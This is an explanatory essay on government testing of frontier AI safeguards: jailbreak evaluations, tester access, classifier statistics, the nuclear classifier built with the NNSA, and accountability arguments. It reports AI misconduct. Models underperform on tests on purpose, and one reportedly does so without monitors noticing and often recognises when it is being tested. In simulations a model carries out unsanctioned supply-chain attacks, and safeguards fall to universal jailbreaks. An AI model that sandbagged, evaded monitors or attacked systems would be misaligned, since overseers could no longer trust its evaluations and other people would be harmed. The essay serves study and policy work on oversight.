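A safeguard test begins with a statement of what the safeguards must prevent. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers write this down, along with the kind of attacker they have in mind, and then list the protections they rely on. Developers usually have several. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse, adds classifiers (separate models that watch inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones), and looks for misuse afterwards so it can act against the users responsible. An attacker has to get past all of these, so testing only refusals will make a product look weaker than it is.

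The testers then need a set of forbidden requests. They could write their own, but it helps to see the developer's rules, which determine what counts as a failure. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers.

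They must also decide what resources their imaginary attacker has, because a teenager with one account and a free afternoon poses a different threat from a team of specialists with months to spend. Government testers usually play the specialists, and developers often give them advantages that no real attacker would have. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones. It also showed them the scores its classifiers gave their attempts. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI received helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

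UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this kind of in-depth access as necessary for AISI's work. But the access also makes results harder to interpret, because a tester who can see the classifier's score and can't be banned will find weaknesses that an outsider might never reach. OpenAI noted that by the end of its own test, AISI set off many warnings while developing an attack, which would probably have got a real user banned. That is plausible, though a patient attacker could spread the work over many accounts. Reports of safeguard results should therefore always describe the access testers had.

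Testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, since a model may answer a single forbidden request by chance. AISI also checks the quality of the answers, because a jailbroken model may comply but produce nonsense. Under the universal jailbreaks in its trends report, models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards would. Helpful-only models provide the standard for this comparison.

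By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Because a pass-or-fail result can't distinguish between systems that all fail, AISI also measures how much work the jailbreak took. In one comparison of two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the older one, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to break the newer one. AISI calls this a 40-fold difference. The comparison covers only biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily. AISI often found it much easier to get forbidden help on other subjects from the same models, so a good result on biology can't replace a test on hacking.

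The testers report what they find, the developer changes its safeguards, and the testers try again. AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, meeting about once a week. Repetition matters because a variant of a blocked attack may still work. AISI also advises developers to keep reassessing their safeguards after release, as outsiders discover new jailbreaks. For example, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that researchers used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

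### What it means when no attack succeeds

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 1%, or 10,000 successes per million attempts. To lower that limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts with no successes.

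Even this calculation is too optimistic because it treats attempts as independent, when real attackers learn from each refusal and share what works. It also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble the public's, which nobody can know before release.

How much protection a developer's reported refusal rate implies depends on how many attempts an attacker makes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other 8.5% of attempts succeed and attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 of them has an 83% chance of getting through at least once. The classifiers would then have to catch the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test that allows for persistent attackers, in which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of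 attacks.

### What short tests miss

Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two versions of Mythos Preview. The early checkpoint was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners on April 7 was much stronger, about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's index of some fifteen benchmarks, with a margin of error from three months to thirteen. The British government's AISI published results in April that came from the early checkpoint, so until it published new ones in May, its public scores for Mythos Preview described a weaker model than the one companies were already using.

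A model can also become more dangerous without changing. The AI Security Institute has listed new agent frameworks and new ways around safeguards as developments that can give users abilities the original test did not reveal.

Testing before release may also come too late, because a developer's own staff use a model first, possibly for some time before government access under Executive Order 14409 begins. OpenAI decided that Astra's hacking ability called for protection even inside the company. Under its own rules, OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints, monitored the model's use of tools, and required it to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, before staff could use it.

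Weak elicitation is probably a more common problem. In an experiment described in its trends report, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model. The model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. A tester with only a few days of access could not have done this work. Spending more on tokens also helps. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A criminal with a better scaffold or a larger budget might therefore get a model to succeed at a task it failed in government testing.

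A model may recognize a test and behave differently, and this is the hardest problem to measure. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. AISI found that some models could sandbag when told to, and that its detection methods became less accurate on a more complex task. By December 2025 it had not caught a model sandbagging unprompted. The problem has since become more serious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. According to Forkast, the private testing organization Apollo Research found signs that Astra recognized the test in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length.

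These findings don't show that Astra hid its abilities. OpenAI had pushed it to evade the monitors, and a model can recognize a test, especially one as obviously artificial as a capture-the-flag challenge, and still do its best. Recognition is a bigger problem in tests of how a model behaves when it could break a rule, since the model might behave well only because it believes someone is watching. OpenAI accepts that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

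### What a government result can certify

Government tests are much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. When Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", AISI could confirm that at least one version of the model could take over a simulated network with no defenders. One working universal jailbreak likewise proves that a safeguard can fail. More testing might show that a problem is worse than the first result suggested, but it can't overturn a verified success. A failed attack or a low score is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have had too little time, a poor scaffold or an early checkpoint.

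An accurate certificate would therefore be quite narrow. For a capability test, it would list the checkpoint, tools, budget and number of attempts, and give the success rate with its margin of error. For a safeguard test, it would list the forbidden subject, the testers' access and the hours they needed to find a jailbreak.

Such a certificate could not establish how much harm the model will do, because that depends on who uses it and how well their targets are defended. Testers have to study these things separately. UK AISI has begun to do so in biology, where it found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This is closer to a measure of real risk than any quiz score, though writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out.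 For safeguards, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument from test results to a conclusion about the risk of misuse. The testers leave it to the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

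## The view that government testing strengthens accountability

A week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak said in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that only the organizations developing AI were testing its safety. He argued that Britain shouldn't rely on them "marking their own homework", because they were competing to build the best models quickest. Supporters of government testing still start from this complaint. They argue that even an honest developer's assurance is worth little to people who can't check it, and that a government can check it better than anyone else.

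### Testers with nothing to sell

A developer that tests its own model chooses which dangers to look for and how hard to look. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that outside testers have more legitimacy partly because they have no conflict of interest in making those choices. They also lose no revenue if a bad result delays a release. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, made a similar point when NIST announced the agreements of May 2026, calling independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI".

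Supporters outside government worry about the same incentives. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that companies in a rush can neglect protection against real dangers. Its example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The security firm Enkrypt AI found R1 more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and other harmful material. But Enkrypt AI is a private company, so the example supports outside testing in general rather than government testing in particular. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also supports outside testing in general. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach and legal protection for outside evaluators, whether or not they work for a government.

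A nonprofit such as METR has nothing to sell either. The case for a *government* tester therefore depends more on what a government knows.

### Classified knowledge and the nuclear example

Microsoft does many kinds of testing on its own, but its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the company can test for national security risks only with governments, because the expertise is "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Anthropic likewise says governments have expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modeling (working out who might attack and how).

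This argument is stronger for some dangers than others. Many private firms employ excellent hackers, so in cybersecurity a government mostly adds knowledge of the attackers. With nuclear weapons, the government also knows how the weapons are designed, and American law makes it very hard for a company to acquire that knowledge by itself.

Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons, called "restricted data," is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government and has never seen a secret document. Most other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Anyone who communicates or receives restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, can go to prison. The attorney general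 can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

The government used this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on interviews and public sources, but the government argued that the danger came from putting the concepts together. A judge, with some apprehension, temporarily blocked publication. Zhang and Henderson note that the case does not bind other courts, but they still think a developer would probably be liable if its model put together similar instructions from public sources.

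The act makes it hard for a company to test its model properly. If its staff worked out an answer key for questions about bomb design, they might create restricted data, and sharing the key among themselves could be legally risky. An honest safety team could argue that it had no reason to expect harm. But the judge in the *Progressive* case seems to have inferred the publisher's state of mind largely from how dangerous the information was, so few company lawyers would want to rely on that defense.

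Anthropic got around the problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The Biden administration wanted such tests to become routine, and in its *Memorandum on advancing the United States* it told the Energy Department to develop rapid, systematic tests of nuclear risk, including some that use restricted data.

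After a year of testing, the two sides built a classifier to spot dangerous conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they divided the work:

1. NNSA staff attacked Claude models in a secure environment and learned what a worrying conversation looks like.
2. They wrote a list of warning signs at a level of classification that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
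4. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some innocent, and ran them through the classifier.
5. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

Because the prompts were artificial, the NNSA did not have to share classified material and Anthropic did not have to share its users' conversations.

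In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that the classifier labeled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

The mix of prompts can also be estimated from these percentages. If missed harmful prompts were the only errors and a share *h* of the prompts were harmful, then 0.052*h* = 0.038, so *h* is about 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as almost 4%, at 95% confidence.

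Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter, because very few people ask a chatbot how to build a bomb. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and that the classifier catches about 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

The classifier did raise false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well, but gave no error rates for real traffic, and at that stage the classifier monitored only a percentage of conversations.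 The NNSA had checked labels on artificial prompts, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account of how the classifier performed on real users. Government testing is supposed to reduce this kind of reliance on developers.

Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. The institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarizes her view that the classifier is "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal.

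The law's history provides a partial answer to her. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information alone, and the government classified his work. A model trained on public text might also produce such a design. The NNSA was in a good position to determine whether Claude could. But Anthropic's account does not include the NNSA's findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier guards against a serious danger or a hypothetical one.

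The example is still good evidence that government testing can add to a developer's work rather than replace it. Anthropic itself built and ran a safeguard for the nuclear problem, which it could hardly have designed without the NNSA's list, and it planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### One team for several companies

Sharing specialists also saves money. If the five companies with CAISI agreements each built a testing team, each would have to pay for the right scientists, security clearances and secure rooms. Assuming that testing each company's models costs the same either way, using one public team instead would save the cost of assembling four teams.

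The saving is probably largest for nuclear and biological weapons, where experts are scarce. Brookings makes a related argument, without a cost figure, when it calls for a government center where companies could get their models examined by recognized experts. Small developers would benefit most. Zhang and Henderson observe that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but that smaller ones will need a clear process as their models approach dangerous levels of ability.

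If a single government team has a blind spot, though, it will miss the same fault in every company's models. Five company teams would waste a lot of effort repeating each other's work, but one of them might notice a fault the others had missed.

A public team can also compare rival companies' models before release, which the companies can't easily do because they have good reason to keep unreleased models from each other. AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, so it can tell whether a developer's new safeguards are strong by industry standards or only better than its previous ones.

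Brookings cites NIST's work on facial recognition as a precedent. Since 2017, developers have voluntarily submitted their algorithms to NIST, which ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the rankings to choose a product, which gives developers a financial reason to improve. Brookings would like an institute within NIST to do the same for frontier models.

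Neither institute does this regularly for American models. UK AISI says its trends report is not meant to compare specific models or developers. Readers learn that one system was much harder to jailbreak than another, but not which company to buy from. Officials may know which system is which, and they can ask the company with the weaker one what went wrong, but customers can't pressure it.

Fair rankings would also be harder to produce for language models than for facial recognition, because scores depend so much on elicitation. AISI considers it an open question how much elicitation to do for each model when time is short, and how that affects comparisons. A company could reasonably complain if testers spent two weeks on its rival's model and only two days on its own.

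### Preparing the state's own defenses

Testing can be useful even if the developer ignores the results. A government that knows what the next models can do has time to warn hospitals, brief its security services and repair its own networks. For example, AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could take over a small simulated network gave other organizations a reason to check their defenses.

AISI gives preparing government for advances in AI as much weight as helping developers. Beaumont (2025), AISI's director, reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute ran exercises and briefings with national security partners to help officials plan for new AI abilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* mentions preparing for "rapid transformative impacts" on society and national security. OpenAI, a developer, also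 accepts the argument. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists governments that "lack the information they need to respond" among the sources of risk.

This is a good reason for a government to test models, but it has little to do with accountability. A ministry that strengthens its networks after a worrying test has protected the public without requiring the developer to explain anything. The benefit also depends on the government getting access early enough to act, and a few days' warning would do little for a hospital with old software.

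### An informed judge

In Bovens's terms, government testing does more to supply explanation and judgment than consequences.

Testers can demand fuller explanations than the public gets. Anthropic gave the institutes details of how its safeguards worked, its internal reports and a record of known vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the testers challenged its assumptions and identified where it needed more evidence about likely threats. A journalist reading a published safety report can't ask the company such questions and might not know to ask them.

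The institutes also bring their own expert judgment. In November 2024, the American institute published an evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which, according to Brookings, testers used publicly available jailbreaks to get around the model's built-in safeguards. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models. Developers sometimes publish bad news about their own models, and OpenAI had disclosed other worrying facts about Astra, but government testing makes the public less dependent on their willingness to do so.

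OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that outside analysis helps it spot issues it might otherwise miss and "builds accountability and trust in our systems". It doesn't say who it is accountable to, and any consequences would have to come from someone other than the institutes. AISI describes itself as a "constructive partner" to developers. A partner may well get better access and faster fixes than a judge would, but it will probably be more reluctant to embarrass the company in public.

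### What the argument needs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a strong claim to be a competent judge of AI models, because it employs senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and has substantial computing resources. But its researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This makes it harder for them to find out why a model behaves as it does, though they can still judge its behaviour.

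Secrecy makes testers' mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside experts check the NSA's work under Executive Order 14409, and proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure facilities and relevant experience, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. This would take more time and money, but testers could still use classified knowledge, and outside experts would have a chance to find errors.

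Developers also have to listen to outside testers. When Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, one reason it gave was that some outside testers had found the model "qualitatively" different from any they had tested before. Anthropic didn't say whether those testers worked for a government. The decision suggests that outside testers can influence a company's choice of safeguards, though Anthropic's own test results also supported the decision.

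Finally, the testers must be free to speak publicly about what they find. UK AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that, until it published that report in December 2025, it had shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies. The view that government testing strengthens accountability looked weaker still in the fall of 2026, when CAISI was no longer publishing its research and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI might lose access to new models.

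Even if a government tester meets all these conditions, the argument supports using its tests only in addition to the developer's own. Suppose the developer's tests and the government's each catch 80% of dangerous faults and miss faults independently. Together they catch 96%, because the government's tests catch 80% of the faults that the developer's miss. If the developer stops testing, the figure falls to 80%. In practice, the two would tend to miss more of the same faults than this, so adding government tests would help less, but dropping the developer's tests would still let more faults through.

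The companies that take part say government testing adds to their other testing. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of further testing on its biological safeguards, in three separate campaigns, alongside AISI's work. Anthropic also pays members of the public to find flaws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sets out the company's position. He wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, while companies face independent audits and must report serious incidents. But he also wants CAISI to help move safety policy toward preventing harm, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Critics have noticed that a company could support government testing because it wants this shift away from accountability.

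## The view that government testing lets developers shed their own duty

When Sam Altman announced in the summer of 2024 that OpenAI would give the American institute early access to its next major model, the company needed good news about safety. It had largely dissolved an internal safety team, and senior people including Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had left. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* suggested that the deal might be a way to regain trust, and said a government "stamp of approval" would help. Some people worry that a company will do less for safety while the government's involvement reassures the public, though TechRadar didn't claim that OpenAI cut its own safety work because officials were about to test its models.

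The argument applies even to companies that aren't cynical. The developer builds the model, profits from it and is the only party that can repair it, so the duty to make it safe belongs to the developer. Companies take such duties seriously partly because neglect would hurt them. When officials test the model too, they catch some faults for free and can share the blame for the rest, so neglect would hurt the company less. But the officials accept no responsibility for what they miss, so part of the duty has left the company and nobody else has taken it on.

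### Who argues this about AI

Hardly anyone seems to have made the whole argument about AI. Emma Hatheway, who studies technology policy at Columbia University, comes closest. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), she argues that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. She also doubts that CAISI is independent of the industry. But she doesn't say that developers test less because the government tests, and she proposes more outside testing, by a network of university and nonprofit institutes with their own computing power and stable funding. Her comparison with medicines fits the argument better, because drug companies have to run clinical trials themselves, under the Food and Drug Administration's rules.

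In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026), a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, makes a related complaint about developers' own safety frameworks. These let the developer decide which risks are tolerable, and they describe a failure as something the model did, as when people say that a model "went rogue". Singhal thinks this hides the role of the people who chose the training data, wrote the model's principles and set the thresholds. He is writing about blaming the model, not government testers, but in both cases the blame shifts from the company to something that won't pay for the damage.

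The rest of the argument comes from general theory about officials, computing and nuclear power that was not written with government testers of AI in mind.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the central difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort what responsibility means. He would rather ask whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether that person could have done otherwise.

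Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the excuses people give in large organizations, including "If I don't do it, someone else will." He rejects this excuse because everyone else could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. His version excuses people who take part in something harmful, but a safety team could adapt it to excuse an omission by saying "If we don't catch this, the government will." AISI could make a similar excuse about developers, since it calls itself a secondary check and leaves the main work to them. If both excuses were valid, nobody would be accountable for a flaw that both the developer and AISI missed.

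A flaw that gets past two testers is easier to judge than many of Thompson's cases. If either tester had caught it and the developer had then fixed it, the harm would not have happened, so both failures were causes. It is harder to judge whether the developer can plead ignorance. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely has no excuse, even without foreseeing the exact mistake. By this standard, a developer that had cut back its own biology tests could not plead ignorance, but one that missed a nuclear danger because the law kept the relevant knowledge from it probably could.

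The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in a 1996 essay, which warned that accountability was eroding as societies handed more work to computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper she co-wrote, update her four barriers to accountability for machine learning:

- **Many hands.** Different people choose the data, design the system, train it and monitor it, often with components from other companies.
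- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, so nobody is to blame for them.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, which can't bear moral blame.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies own their software but disclaim responsibility for it in their terms of service.

Government testing adds another party that companies can point to when an AI model contributes to harm. Suppose a software firm builds a chatbot on a frontier model, and the chatbot helps someone plan a cyberattack. The firm can blame the developer for the model, and the developer can blame the firm for how it set up the chatbot. If the government tested the model and raised no concerns, both can also cite that in their defense.

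A developer could argue that jailbreaks, like software bugs, are unavoidable, since AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025. But Cooper and colleagues point out that the line between an unavoidable error and a careless one moves as tools improve. Government tests can help draw that line. A developer whose safeguards fail in ten minutes can't easily claim to have done its best when another system's safeguards last seven hours. Cooper and colleagues also think that tracing a harm through the many people who contributed to it is a solvable technical challenge. Dated records of who tested which version, and what they reported, would help. Whether government testing blurs or clarifies responsibility therefore depends partly on what records testers keep and who can see them.

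### Prime responsibility in nuclear safety

The nuclear industry has an explicit rule against passing the duty on. *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets international nuclear safety standards, gives prime responsibility for safety to the person or organization responsible for the facility. The operator keeps this responsibility for the facility's whole lifetime, even with a government license, and it "cannot be delegated". Regulators have important responsibilities of their own, mainly for setting standards, but these don't replace the operator's. A footnote allows that a government or an employer may assume responsibility in some circumstances.

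Applied to AI, the principle would mean a developer could never cite a government test as a reason to do less. It also gives a reason to keep the two sets of tests separate. The IAEA relies on "defence in depth", a series of independent protections in which the next remains if one fails. A developer that weakens its own tests because officials will run more leaves something closer to one layer of protection than two.

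Nuclear operators keep the prime responsibility for safety even though they face much stricter government checks than AI developers do, so the comparison doesn't count against government involvement. The IAEA requires an independent regulator with adequate legal authority, and an operator can't start up a facility until it has shown the regulator that its safety measures are adequate. But that regulator can make operators take their responsibility seriously by keeping a reactor shut, and AISI and CAISI have no comparable power over AI developers.

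The operator is also less clear in AI. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and sells access is the obvious candidate. If another company builds a product on the model, that company also controls some of the risk. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no control over how people use it, though it still decided to publish.

### Four ways to shed the duty

A developer could test less because the government will also test its model, without announcing this as a policy. Suppose the head of a safety team asks for five more biologists, and the finance department asks why the company needs them when AISI already has biologists testing the same model. The company might well refuse the request, and would record the refusal as an ordinary budget decision. This is an example of what economists call moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone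 else bears part of the consequences.

A developer could also keep testing as much as before but use the government's test as a seal of approval. Thompson gives the example of the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Investors trusted the agencies to judge which securities were safe, and the agencies gave their highest rating to some of the riskiest. Banks could then sell these securities to buyers who might otherwise have questioned them.

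Government testers have tried to prevent this. In late 2024, AISI's then director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model's safety. The industry body techUK (2024) also stressed that AISI did not intend its evaluations to label systems safe or unsafe. Even so, Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* suggests that procurement teams may at first have seen AISI's work as reassurance, and warns companies that they still have to check AI services themselves. Developers can encourage the misunderstanding without saying anything false, as when OpenAI mentioned the government tests of o1 but not their results.

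Another complaint is that the public pays for a private company's quality control. According to Ilott and Leung, AISI's staff spent thousands of hours building its tests, and it evaluated 16 models in its first year. If a developer would otherwise have bought the same tests, taxpayers have given it a subsidy. Most of the savings from sharing one public team of specialists go to some of the world's richest technology companies. But the public also benefits, including through early warning of new dangers. The complaint is strongest where a government test finds ordinary flaws that the developer could have found.

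Charging developers a fee would end the subsidy, but a tester that depended on those fees might come under the kind of pressure the rating agencies faced. The agencies gave their high ratings under relentless pressure from investment banks, and rating these complex securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse.

Finally, a tester that has helped to fix a product may become reluctant to condemn it. AISI, for example, helped OpenAI repair GPT-5's safeguards before release. If AISI had then declared them inadequate, it would have been criticizing work that was partly its own, and it might have put its next round of access at risk. Thompson describes the general difficulty: "Knowing more may require depending more." Overseers need inside knowledge and often get it from people they have come to like.

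Reluctance can also come from a tester's official role. The agency that oversaw oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico was supposed to both promote the industry and police it. Thompson thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even if the agency hadn't also been corrupt. After the 2010 oil spill, the government split the agency into three. CAISI has a similar conflict because it tests American companies' models and also defends those companies against foreign regulation. AISI has no such formal role, and it has published unflattering results about OpenAI's models, so a tester that helps a developer can still publish criticism of its models.

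### A worked illustration of developer effort

A second tester brings its full benefit only if the developer doesn't do less in response. The calculation below shows what can happen if it does, using illustrative numbers that aren't estimates for any real company or institute.

Suppose an AI model has one dangerous flaw. The developer catches it with probability x, and the testing costs kx²/2, where k reflects how hard flaws are to find. The square means that each further improvement costs more than the last. If the developer misses the flaw, the government catches it with probability g, and the developer then fixes it. A flaw that both miss costs the developer D, for example in lost customers and lawsuits. A flaw that the government catches costs the developer P, for example through a delayed launch or an embarrassing report. The developer's expected cost is

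kx²/2 + (1 − x)[(1 − g)D + gP]

Raising x slightly adds testing costs at a rate of kx and saves the amount in square brackets. The developer spends the least overall when the two are equal, which gives

x = [(1 − g)D + gP]/k

as long as the result is no more than 1. The chance that both miss the flaw is (1 − x)(1 − g). If D/k is 0.8 and the government catches half of the flaws that reach it, the results are as follows.

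| Arrangement | Developer catches the flaw | Both miss it | Developer's spending on tests | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government test | 80% | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| Government test, P = 0 | 40% | 30% | 25 | 67 |
| Government test, P = D/2 | 60% | 20% | 56 | 88 |
| Government test, P = D | 80% | 10% | 100 | 100 |

In the last two columns, 100 is the figure without a government test.

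If the developer loses nothing when the government test catches a flaw, adding that test raises the chance that a flaw gets through from 20% to 30%, because the developer cuts its own spending on tests by three-quarters. The developer's total expected cost falls by a third, while the public pays for the government test.

When the developer loses as much from being caught by the government test as from a public failure, the test halves the risk. Officials are equally skilled in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from P, which determines whether the developer still has a reason to find the flaw before officials do.

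Better government testing can make up for a low P, but with P at zero, the test reduces the risk only if g is above 0.75. A mediocre tester does the most damage, because the chance that a flaw gets through peaks at about 31% when the government catches 37.5% of the flaws that reach it. Weaker testing needs a bigger penalty. If the government catches only a quarter of the flaws that reach it, testing makes the public safer only if P is more than two-thirds of D.

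In the United States, P is probably fairly low, since developers are free to ignore CAISI's findings and the public rarely sees them. Secrecy therefore lowers the penalty for being caught, as well as keeping the public uninformed. P is unlikely to be zero, because repairing safeguards just before a launch takes time, and the officials who learn about a bad flaw may work for a government that the company wants as a customer. In Britain, AISI probably raises P somewhat by publishing findings about named models.

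The export controls that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 don't fit P very well. Officials apparently acted on a jailbreak that became known after release, so the controls are closer to an increase in D, the loss from a flaw that everyone missed. That should encourage developers to test more.

### What the illustration leaves out

A government test could change D itself. Suppose the developer can shift a quarter of the blame for a failure to the officials who missed the flaw, so that D/k falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If P is zero and the government still catches half of the flaws that reach it, the developer now catches only 30% of flaws, and the chance that both miss a flaw rises to 35%. Government approval could therefore make developers test less. But reputation can also have the opposite effect. Engineers may hate having outsiders find a flaw they missed, even if the public never hears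 about it, and that would raise P.

Government testing is also safer for some kinds of flaw than for others. Suppose the developer loses nothing by failing the test (P is zero). If the developer alone would catch no more than half of the flaws (D/k is 0.5 or less), any government test reduces the risk. Above that level, testing reduces the risk only if g exceeds 2 − k/D. For a developer that would catch 90% by itself, the government would have to catch at least 89% of the flaws that reach it. So such testing does the most harm where developers are already good at finding flaws, and the most good where they can find very few, as with nuclear secrets. A government worried about weakening developers' efforts should therefore concentrate on the tests that companies can't run.

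If a company learns from a government report how to find similar flaws more cheaply, k falls. With g at 0.5 and P at zero, a one-third cut in k would bring the risk back down to 20%. Such a cut is plausible if the report explains in detail how a jailbreak works, but much less so if it gives only a score on a classified test.

Two assumptions make the results too favorable to government testing. The first is that the developer fixes every flaw that officials find, but under a voluntary agreement the developer can ignore their reports. The second is that officials are as likely to catch a hard flaw as an easy one, but they would probably miss the same flaws that a good company team misses.

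### The reply that developers keep the blame

Supporters of government testing reply that the duty stays with the developer, who still decides whether to release the model. Ilott and Leung called the companies "ultimately responsible" for their models' safety, and techUK emphasized that the release decision remains theirs. The AI Safety Institute also ruled out being a regulator in its first account of its approach. If whoever makes the release decision takes the blame, D stays high and the developer has a strong reason to keep testing.

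This is a convincing account of who *deserves* the blame. On Thompson's criteria, a developer that could have delayed a release, and should have known that its own tests were inadequate, can't excuse itself by pointing to AISI. A government tester might also be at fault for careless work, but that wouldn't reduce the developer's fault.

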